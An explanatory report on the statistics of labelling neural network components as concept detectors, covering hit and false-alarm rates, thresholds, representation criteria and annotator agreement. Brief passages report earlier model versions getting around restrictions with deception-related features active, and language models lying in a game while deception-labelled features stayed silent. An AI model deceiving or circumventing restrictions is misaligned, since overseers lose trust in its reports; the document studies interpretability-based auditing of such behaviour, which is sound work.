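# How to decide that a part of a neural network represents a concept: thresholds, error rates and evidence

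## What is being decided, and the two ways to be wrong

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an image or a stretch of text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and researchers look for parts of it whose activity varies with something a person can name, such as buses, legal clauses or lies. When they find one, they write that the part "represents" or "encodes" the concept, or call it a "detector". Before making such a claim, somebody compared the part's activity with a set of judgements about the inputs, computed a score, and decided that the score was high enough.

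### Components and concepts

The best-known candidate is the neuron. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define a language model's neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer, and count it as having fired when its activation is positive. In an image network the counterpart is a channel, a filter that the network applies across the whole image. Researchers usually reduce the channel's activation map to one number by taking the average or the maximum. A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is a unit of an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each of these gives one number per input, and "component" refers to any of them.

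Researchers went beyond single neurons because they are hard to label. Anthropic explains in an account of its own work that each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. SAE features are an attempt to find units that each need only one label. Anthropic also tried them out as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour in the February 2026 alignment assessment of its Claude Opus 4.6.

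In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two candidate labels for neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The labels, small round whiskers and a curly dense coat, came from the images that activated the neuron most. The neuron fired on 98% of images with a curly coat but only 26% of images with the whiskers, so they kept the coat label and doubted the whiskers label. The 98% rate alone doesn't show that the neuron detects curly coats, because a neuron that also fired on 90% of all other images could have the same rate.

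Such a test needs a precise definition of the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns the probability that the concept is present, just as the component takes an input and returns an activity. Human annotators usually supply zeros and ones, while a labelling model supplies values in between, which researchers often round to zero or one at a cutoff of one half. Defining the function means settling cases that the concept's wording leaves open. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues had to decide whether the label "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they chose to include both.

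### Firing against label

With a yes or no from the component and a yes or no from the label, every input lands in one of four boxes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, provide counts for a real case. They ran AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly, 1,241 of them of Monarch butterflies. One hidden unit looked like a Monarch detector, because 59 of the 60 images that excited it most were Monarchs. A threshold just below those 60 gives this table:

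| | Monarch butterfly | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 59 (hits) | 1 (false alarm) | 60 |
| Unit silent | 1,182 (misses) | 720,294 (correct rejections) | 721,476 |
| Total | 1,241 | 720,295 | 721,536 |

Most of the scores in the literature are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Ratio | Value for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | inputs with the concept / all inputs | 1,241 / 721,536 = 0.0017 |
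| Hit rate (recall) | hits / inputs with the concept | 59 / 1,241 = 0.048 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / inputs without the concept | 1 / 720,295 = 0.0000014 |
| Precision | hits / all firings | 59 / 60 = 0.98 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | 59 / 1,242 = 0.048 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 118 / 1,301 = 0.091 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 ratio by (hits + false alarms + misses) shows that F1 equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). The two measures therefore always rank candidates in the same order, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. But a cutoff for one must be converted before it is used for the other, since an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

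AUROC uses the tables from every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the component fire on more inputs, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the probability that a random input with the concept activates the component more than a random input without it, with ties counting as one half. A component unrelated to the concept scores 0.5, and one that separates the inputs perfectly scores 1.

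The unit's precision is very high, but it misses 95% of the Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that maximizes informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Informedness at that threshold was 0.82, and the unit caught most of the Monarchs, but about 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else, because other images outnumber Monarchs by 580 to one. They concluded that the label "Monarch detector" was a mistake, but granted that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is ultimately a matter of terminology.

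Precision alone would not have revealed the butterfly unit's low hit rate. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives a worked example of a rule on the activity of two neurons. The rule holds for 2,900 of 4,000 images with a certain visual feature and for 31 of 3,203 without it. Its precision is 98.9%, almost the same as the butterfly unit's, but its hit rate is 72.5%, compared with 5% for the unit.

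The difference matters because the most common way to label a component is to look at the inputs that excite it most, and those inputs can reveal false alarms but never misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each SAE feature, they gave a language model fifteen texts on which the feature fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. Among 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to make a feature fire as indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, against 83% for genuine examples, so poor writing by the language model does not explain the misses. The 82 features are only 6% of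 those tested, but Tian and colleagues had already filtered out about four fifths of their sample, and they say the filters may have favoured simpler features.

### Two thresholds

Researchers use "threshold" for two different numbers. The **activation threshold** is the value above which a component counts as firing on an input. The **declaration cutoff** is the score above which the researcher declares that a component represents a concept. The researcher applies it once to each pairing of a component with a concept.

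Researchers set the activation threshold in very different ways. Huang and colleagues, like Feldhus and Kopf, use zero. Oikarinen and colleagues use a top share of activations, such as the highest 5%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the median of all positive activations, pooled over every feature of an SAE. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, set the threshold at various fractions of the highest recorded activation, and the choice greatly affected their results. A neuron labelled "buffet" fired on 32.7% of images without a buffet when the threshold was zero, 12.4% when it was 20% of the maximum, and 0.8% when it was 60%.

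Changing the declaration cutoff changes the list of findings but not when any unit fires. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), a method for following neurons through training, counts a neuron as interpretable when its similarity to a concept exceeds a value τ. Lowering τ increased the number of interpretable neurons, and setting it too high left none, but the broad pattern of later layers being more interpretable than early ones held as τ changed. Other declaration cutoffs that Gale and colleagues cite are a precision above 0.75, which the butterfly unit easily exceeds, and an IoU above 0.04, which the tool Network Dissection uses.

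A decision about whether a component represents a concept can be wrong in two ways. It can declare a pair of component and concept that isn't real, which is a false discovery, or fail to declare one that is, which is a miss. Counting these errors takes a separate table, with one entry for each pair. *INTENSE* (2026) is a method for finding what living neurons respond to, and its test data are synthetic, so the real pairs are known. With 500 neurons and 20 behavioural features there are 10,000 possible pairs, of which 500 are real. Suppose that a cutoff declares 600 pairs and 450 of them are real. Then 150 declarations, a quarter of the total, are false discoveries, and 50 real pairs are missed. If pairs were declared at random, about 95% of the declarations would be false. In a trained network the real pairs are unknown, so researchers must estimate the share of false discoveries indirectly.

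A unit can make very few errors on inputs and still be wrongly declared a concept detector. The butterfly unit raised one false alarm in 720,295 opportunities, but on Gale and colleagues' reading, calling it a Monarch detector was still a false discovery. A group of components can also fall short of a standard that each member meets. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, selects every SAE feature whose precision for a concept reaches a cutoff such as 0.8, and counts the group as firing whenever any member does. The group's precision can be lower than that of every member, because the members tend to fire correctly on the same inputs while each adds false alarms of its own.

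### Which side is the truth

From here on, we treat the component as the detector and the label as the truth. Recall is the share of inputs with the concept on which the component fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on inputs with the concept. Dalal et al., Gale et al. and Yan et al. follow the same convention.

Huang and colleagues reverse the roles used here, treating the verbal explanation as the prediction and the neuron's behaviour as the truth. The precision of 0.64 that they report for explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons is therefore a hit rate in this report's terms, and their recall of 0.50 is a precision. The error types also swap. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not fire on a mention of Thursday. They count this as a Type I error, or false positive, of the explanation, but it is a miss when the neuron is the detector. The same neuron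 fired in a sentence about Philadelphia, which is a Type II error, or false negative, for them and a false alarm here.

Oikarinen and colleagues call their version of this reversal the "simulation" framing, as opposed to "classification", and describe the choice between the two as arbitrary. Under the simulation framing, the share of top images that show the concept is called "recall", though this report calls it precision, and the AUROC defined above is called "Inverse AUC". The same three researchers used the opposite convention in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* that year. Because the names vary, it is safer to tell precision from recall by the denominator. IoU and F1 are the same under both conventions because they treat the two sides alike.

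"False alarm rate" is even more confusing, because its meaning can change within a single paper. In their methods section, Gale and colleagues define it as we do here, as the share of images outside the class that lie above the threshold. In their results, they give the butterfly unit a false alarm rate of more than 99%, but there they mean the share of its firings that are wrong. Under the first definition, the rate could not exceed 18%, because the hit rate cannot exceed 1 and the gap between the two rates was 0.82. The same confusion occurs in weather forecasting. *Corrigendum* (2009), a note in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, reports that 10 of 26 articles with the terms "false alarm rate" or "false alarm ratio" used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Its writers published the note because they had confused the two terms themselves.

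The confusion can make a weak label look strong. The buffet neuron fires on 12.374% of images without a buffet, and Dalal and colleagues mistakenly infer that at most about 12.374% of its detections are wrong. If one image in a hundred showed a buffet, and the neuron fired on every one of those, about 92% of its detections would still be wrong.

"Prevalence" here means the share of inputs that contain the concept, whereas *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses the word for how often a feature fires.

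### What the errors cost

A false discovery puts a wrong label into later work that relies on it, such as a theory of how the network computes or a safety audit. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays using a neuron labelled "lung opacity", when the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who believed the label would have a bad reason for trusting the diagnosis.

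Audits of language models already rely partly on such labels. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* of April 2026, Anthropic reported that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while earlier versions of the model got around restrictions. It concluded that those versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even when this was unclear from their written reasoning. This conclusion depends on the features being labelled correctly.

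Labels about deception have failed elsewhere. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a game in which lying about one's role was the way to win, and tracked features from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. An auditor who relied on the inactive features would have reported that the model was honest. The study is small, and the paper calls its findings preliminary. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's own labels are right. The features it tested may also track something real, such as text *about* betrayal, which their labels describe too broadly.

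A miss is a failure to detect a real representation. If no component passes the cutoff for deception, an auditor may conclude that the network does not represent deception, when in fact the cutoff was too strict or the concept was spread over several components. Misses are also harder to correct than false labels, because a miss leaves no published label for other researchers to retest.

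## Stating what the claim asserts

Whether a cutoff is too strict or too lax depends on the claim it is meant to support. A hit rate of 5% is compatible with the claim that a unit's activity has something to do with Monarch butterflies, but not with the claim that the unit picks them out. People use "represents" for both claims. Machine learning researchers often use the word for any intermediate activation, as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), whereas philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for internal states that help explain what a system does. In Harding's view, how much evidence a representational claim needs depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. A researcher therefore can't justify a cutoff without first specifying the claim, and a cutoff borrowed from another study is suitable only to the extent that the two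 studies' claims match.

### Four claims

Most statements about a component and a concept amount to one of these:

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component's activity differs between inputs with and without the concept | On fresh inputs, knowing the activity does not help to predict the label |
| Detection | The component has few misses and few false alarms | In a representative sample, the component stays silent on many inputs with the concept, or many of its firings fall on inputs without it |
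| Use | The model relies on the activity as information about the concept | Removing the activity makes no difference to outputs that depend on the concept |
| Representation | The activity stands for the concept, so the model can also be wrong about an input because of it | When the component fires on an input without the concept, the model does not go on to treat the input as having it |

The AlexNet butterfly unit is a correlate of Monarchs but not a detector of them.

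Each claim commits the researcher to more than the last, but a component can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one. AlexNet might rely on the butterfly unit for the few images on which the unit fires, which would make the use claim true and the detection claim false. A component can also detect a concept perfectly even if no later part of the network uses its activity. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, so a high F1 is not evidence that the network uses the component.

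### Which errors a detection claim allows

Researchers disagree about what it means to detect a concept. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs or, strictly speaking, as the set of activation vectors those inputs produce. The region where a component fires is a second set. The researchers assess whether a network has learned the concept by how well the two sets match, and they define three standards for judging the match.

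Detection, as they define it, requires only that the component fire wherever the concept is present. Formally, μ(C \ θ) = 0, where C is the set of inputs where the concept is present, θ is the firing region and μ measures size over the observed data. This forbids misses but allows any number of false alarms, so a component that fires on every input detects every concept. Separation requires the component to fire on the concept and on nothing else in the observed data. Approximation also counts misses and false alarms outside the observed data. A firing region can match a concept exactly in the observed data and still include a large area with no training inputs, where new kinds of input may fall. The detection claim in the table above is closest to separation, with some errors allowed.

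Zhang and colleagues' results for SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, show why the population of inputs matters. For each SAE and each letter of the alphabet, they took the narrowest neuron that fired on 70% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) beginning with that letter. The neuron's firing region roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The neuron for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing the *b* neuron scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. They conclude that the SAEs had learned a neighbouring concept, roughly "the letter near the start", and that the held-out score hid this. Anyone who claims that a neuron detects a concept should say which inputs the claim covers.

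The claim should also say whether it concerns one component or several. In an SAE trained on image data, the best single neuron for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five neurons to fire together raised the F1 to 0.768. Failing to find a single neuron that detects tench well therefore doesn't show that the SAE can't detect it with several.

### Whether "detector" is just a word

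If the meaning of "detector" is only a matter of terminology, as Gale and colleagues allow, the dispute may seem pointless, because readers can see what the unit does as long as the paper publishes its counts.

Readers infer a high hit rate from the word "detector". Nobody would call a device a smoke detector if it missed nineteen fires in twenty, even if it never gave a false alarm. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) applied the term to units in networks trained to classify scenes. According to Gale and colleagues, the test behind the label used only the 60 images that activated a unit most. A unit passed as a lamp detector if raters saw a lamp in 50 of them, however many other lamps it missed. Yet a reader would reasonably expect the units to find most of the objects, since the paper's abstract says that one such network can both recognise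 a scene and locate the objects in it.

So in one literature a "detector" may miss almost every instance of its concept, while in another "detection" allows any number of false alarms. This mismatch complicates disagreements about what detectors do. Zhou and colleagues held that their detectors play an important part in identifying objects, but Morcos and colleagues later disputed this because highly selective units in their own networks mattered little to performance. But they measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity for one class with its average for the rest, which is a different property from precision among the top images. Gale and colleagues suggest that such conflicting conclusions may come partly from measures that are not comparable.

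No experiment can settle how many misses a unit may have and still be called a detector. That is a reason to state the number, and to use a plainer phrase such as "high-precision unit" when the hit rate is low or unknown. Some units do meet the strict sense of "detector". In recurrent networks trained to recall several words at once, Bowers and colleagues found units that were more active for every member of a category, such as the letter *j*, than for any non-member. At the right threshold, such a unit has no misses or false alarms.

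### Information and use

Harding offers the most explicit account of what the stronger claims require. She considers a system performing a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Each input produces a vector of activations at some point in the system, and the vectors for all the inputs together form a pattern. The pattern represents a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

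- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

She presents these as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, and not as a strict definition.

To test whether activations *h* carry information about a property *Z*, Harding trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and measures its loss on new inputs. The information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains given the activations. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so H(Z) minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the information. The probe succeeds if its loss is below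 "some threshold", which Harding doesn't specify.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts almost the same condition but requires only that the amount of information be greater than zero. The butterfly unit meets this very low requirement. With the activation threshold set at its top 60 images, the unit's firing carries about 0.0007 bits of information about whether an image shows a Monarch, or 4% of the 0.018 bits of uncertainty. Because almost everything correlates with something, Yetman relies on further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the internal state must play a causal role in that behaviour.

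In Harding's test for use, the researcher intervenes on the activations to reduce the information they carry about the property, leaves other information alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose that a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural should make the two verbs about equally likely. A switch to "was" would also hurt performance, but it would not show that the model had been using the activations to keep track of grammatical number.

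*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. Level 2 falls between carrying information and using it. It requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could read, or both. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can easily read out that identity. Level 3 includes only states that actually affect what happens downstream.

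The correlation claim belongs to Level 1 and the use claim to Level 3. The detection claim is closest to Level 2, because a component that separates inputs at a single threshold holds the information in about the most readable format possible, whether or not anything reads it. Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels and say each suits different research.

They also point out a gap in Level 3. Showing that a component affects a model's output leaves open whether the component has the right label. Similarly, researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a part of its brain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey, but they still debate exactly what its activity represents.

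### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

Harding's third criterion is the contested one. She includes it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her toy example, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher alters the activations to indicate a noun, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a network that judges whether inputs are the same. It describes a case in which part of the network misrepresents two inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help explain the network's wrong answer.

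One of Yetman's two objections to Harding's account is that it ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, so it would be odd to say that it represents the city only for the walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman is right about labels intended for general use. An auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" expects the label to hold in conversations that nobody tested. But any one experiment uses particular inputs, so Harding's narrower wording accurately describes what it can show, and the general claim needs evidence from several tasks.

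Yetman also objects to including misrepresentation among the criteria. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can get by with a map that is wrong about everything else. A map's accuracy or inaccuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, also finds a misrepresentation criterion redundant for its purposes.

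These examples are a stronger objection to Harding's test than to her criterion. The test involves checking whether a correction improves the output. Correcting the side streets would not help the highway driver, so the test can miss a real misrepresentation. Harding accepts that misrepresentation usually, but not always, harms performance. Her criterion, however, requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets it because it is wrong about the side streets. The map counts as wrong only because it is a map of Toronto's streets rather than of whatever it happens to match.

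A component's label needs the same distinction. Baker and colleagues ask readers to suppose that a brain area responds identically to faces and to objects that look like faces. At Level 1 the area represents "face or face-like object" and never makes an error. Its response to an electrical outlet is an error only on a further assumption, such as that the area's task is to identify other people. Yetman's conditions rule out remote alternatives. For example, the map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but its owner does nothing related to ink. The conditions seem less able to distinguish "face" from "face or outlet", because most behaviour related to one is also related to the other, so Harding's argument is stronger on this point.

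The choice of claim changes what a false alarm means. If the claim is that a part of the network detects faces, its firing on an electrical outlet counts against the label "face". If the claim is that the part represents faces, the label may still be correct, because the model may have wrongly represented the outlet as a face. That defence could excuse any false alarm, so it needs evidence that the model went on to treat the outlet as a face, for instance by describing its expression. Alternatively, the picture may have contained a face that the annotator overlooked.

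## Preparing labels and checking agreement

When a component fires on an input labeled negative, either the component or the label may be wrong. The usual scores count the disagreement as the component's error, so the labels must be accurate enough to justify that.

### Who labels, and what they look at

The easiest labels to get come from an existing dataset, but a missing label doesn't always mean that the concept is absent. The images released with *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines the objects a phrase names, have outlines around every object that matches a label, but annotators checked each image for only a handful of labels. A test of a channel for "kettlebell" should leave out the images that nobody checked for kettlebells, because treating them as negatives would count some correct firings as false alarms.

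People can label any concept, but paying them is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check each of 300 images for clear concepts such as lizards. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Having three workers check a single concept across the whole dataset would have cost about $600. Language models cost less, but their labels also need checking.

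The label should also apply to the same unit of text as the activity. A component of a language model produces one number per token, while hedging or sarcasm is a property of a sentence or passage. One solution is to label tokens. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) asked whether a highlighted token, read in its context, matched a description. The other solution is to reduce a passage's activities to one number, which changes the error rates. For example, a passage might count as positive if the component fires on any of its tokens. A component that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand would then fire on about a third of 400-token passages that lack the concept, if the false alarms are independent.

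*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage's token activations to a single vector, using trained probes rather than single components. On average the choice mattered little, with the best rule reaching an AUROC of 0.780 and the common practice of taking the last token reaching 0.764. But on six concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.04 to 0.11.

Random sampling gives unbiased rates but requires many labels for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one image in a thousand, a random thousand will contain about one example. Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers more of the images that activated the neuron and that SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute, rated likely to contain the concept. They weighted each answer to correct for how much more often its image was picked than under random sampling. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling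 with about a thirtieth of the labels.

### Near-miss negatives

Random photographs can't show whether "Monarch" is the right label for a channel, because most of them are easy negatives. A channel that responds to any insect, or to orange patches on green, will also tell Monarchs from trucks and kitchens. Testing the label requires near misses, which are examples that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. *XCOMPS* (2025), a multilingual test of conceptual knowledge, draws its wrong answers from the same category as the right one, from things with similar properties, and from things that appear in similar contexts. For Monarchs, these could be other butterflies, orange-and-black objects, and milkweed with no butterfly on it. For deception, near misses include sarcasm, fiction, honest mistakes and news reports about fraud.

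The dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026) contains conversations in which an honest correction follows a deceptive exchange, and others in which a false retraction follows an honest one. Of the two, only the retraction counts as a falsehood. A component that responds only to a lie earlier in the conversation will misclassify both the correction and the retraction.

Researchers can also make near misses by editing positives. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) replaces a key word with its antonym. For seven of the 17 concepts in PoolBench, including hedging and negation, Agarwal rewrote each positive passage without the words that carried the concept. For the other ten, the negatives came from separate sources in other domains. All six concepts with AUROCs above 0.90 had negatives from separate sources, while the five on which probes did little better than chance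 all had rewritten negatives. Agarwal attributes the poor results to a limit in what the models represent. But the choice of negatives may explain part of the gap, since a probe could succeed on negatives from other domains by recognising the topic. The two groups also contain different kinds of concept, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from the negatives.

In neuroscience, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, looked for brain regions that represent any of 260 visual concepts, relying heavily on a model that predicts brain scans from images. They compared each region's response to the concept with its response to two kinds of near miss: related images, and the same images with the concept edited out. Over 70% of the regions that had been selected by strong activation alone failed this test. The test was strict because it compared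 each image with whichever of its edited versions gave the highest response, and noise alone can raise the highest of several responses.

Researchers should choose near misses by their content, without looking at the component's activity. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people use a feature's description to tell a text that activates the feature from a similar one that does not. This is a sensible test of the description, but the same texts would be useless for measuring the feature's false alarms, because the similar texts were chosen because they do not activate it. Reporting the false-alarm rate on near misses separately also helps, since near misses are usually much rarer in ordinary data than in a test set.

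### Measuring agreement with kappa

A researcher can check the labels by having two annotators label the same inputs independently. Suppose two people read 1,000 texts for sarcasm. Each marks 25 texts as sarcastic, and 10 texts are in both sets.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A does not | 15 | 960 | 975 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 texts, or 97%. But two people who each marked 25 texts at random would also agree on most of them, because most texts would get two noes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

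κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that two annotators marking at random would both say yes or both say no: 0.025 × 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.95125. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa more intuitive when expressed in terms of disagreement. Random marking would produce about 49 disagreements and these annotators had 30, so they avoided 38% of the disagreement expected by chance.

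When a concept is rare, annotators would disagree on few texts by chance, so even a few actual disagreements lower kappa substantially. If each annotator had marked 500 texts, with the same 30 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.94. Equally careful annotators can therefore get very different kappas depending on how common the concept is. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of real cases, wrongly mark 1% of the rest, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90% of texts, with a kappa of 0.80, if half the texts contain the concept, and on 98%, with a kappa of 0.42, if 1% do.

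Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer other measures. For the sarcasm labels, these give:

| Measure | How it differs from kappa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Assumes both annotators mark at the same rate | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Scott's pi with a correction for small samples | 0.38 |
| Positive agreement | Ignores shared noes; same formula as F1 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard coefficient | Ignores shared noes; same formula as IoU | 0.25 |
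| PABAK | Sets chance agreement at 50% | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Uses a chance agreement that cannot exceed 50% | 0.97 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for AC1, whose chance agreement here is only 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.049. AC1 and PABAK make the sarcasm labels look excellent because they count the 960 texts that neither person marked as agreement. These measures are misleading for judging a component, since the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 40 texts that either of them marked. Kappa and positive agreement both show the problem, and their values are nearly equal when a concept is rare.

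Many papers interpret kappa with bands proposed by Landis and Koch: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect" (*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. McHugh considered them too generous for clinical laboratories (*Evaluating inter-rater reliability*), and McHugh's stricter bands would label the sarcasm annotators' agreement "minimal". Stricter bands don't solve the problem of prevalence, because the careful annotators above would still drop to a lower band when the concept became rarer. The bands also don't apply to AC1 (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

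Interpretability papers use the bands too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a rule for classifying features and a language model, and calls it "substantial-to-near-perfect". Half of the features in the sample clearly passed the rule and half clearly failed. If the model disagreed with the rule equally often on features that passed and features that failed, the same error rates would give a kappa of about 0.64 in a sample where only one feature in ten passed. Including borderline features would probably lower it further.

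### How well people and language models agree

Lasy and colleagues measured agreement on a task similar to labelling a concept. Two people and a language model judged 150 texts against descriptions of when a model sends a token to a particular "expert", one of several sub-networks. The two people agreed on 81% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. The people and the language model agreed on 86%, with a kappa of 0.60, and the difference was not statistically significant. The language model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the labels were not very consistent in either case.

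Annotators agree more when the question is more definite. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people judged whether texts showed a specific effect of steering and reached a kappa of 0.85. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators reached 0.83 on whether interpretations of 40 SAE features were plausible, but 0.58 when they chose a relation label for each. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 between people and language models on two criteria, but only 0.48 on whether a plan for validating an explanation was sound. Whether a text is deceptive is probably one of the vaguer questions, unless the researcher first writes down how to label cases such as half-truths.

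Two sets of answers can match almost entirely and still produce different scores. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human annotators gave the same answer to 97.3% of questions about whether SAE features would fire, but the scores based on their answers had a correlation of only 0.74. Measured agreement can also depend on which person the model is compared with. On 40 SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Claude's results had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with another's.

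### How label errors cap the score

Suppose that a component is perfect: it fires on every image with the concept and on no others. The concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, and each label has a 13% chance of being wrong, as on Mechanical Turk. On average, the labels mark 87 of the 100 real examples and 1,287 of the other 9,900 images. Measured against them, the component has 87 hits, 13 false alarms and 1,287 misses, and its F1 is 174 / (174 + 13 + 1,287) = 0.12. In general, with prevalence π and label error rate e, the perfect component's expected score is about

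F1 = 2π(1 − e) / (π + π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e)

If half the images contained the concept, a perfect component would score an F1 of 0.87 at the same error rate. With a cutoff of 0.5, a perfect component would therefore pass for the common concept but fail for the rare one.

Taking a majority vote raises the cap. For the rare concept, it becomes 0.29 with three workers per image and 0.87 with nine, if their errors are independent. In practice, workers often mislabel the same difficult images, so the improvement will be smaller.

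Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is. If an image starts with a 1% chance of containing the concept and workers have a 13% error rate, one yes raises the chance to 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%. When they used SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting chance, they needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together with the weighted sampling, this cut the cost of checking a neuron's label to $0.72, with an expected error of around 12% in the correlation between neuron and concept. However, any bias in SigLIP enters the labels.

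When the true labels are unknown, agreement between annotators roughly indicates the highest score a component can reach. A component that copied annotator A's sarcasm labels exactly would have an F1 of 0.40 against annotator B's. But a component can score higher than this if the annotators make separate mistakes, because one that is right every time will agree with each annotator more than they agree with each other.

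### How many examples are needed

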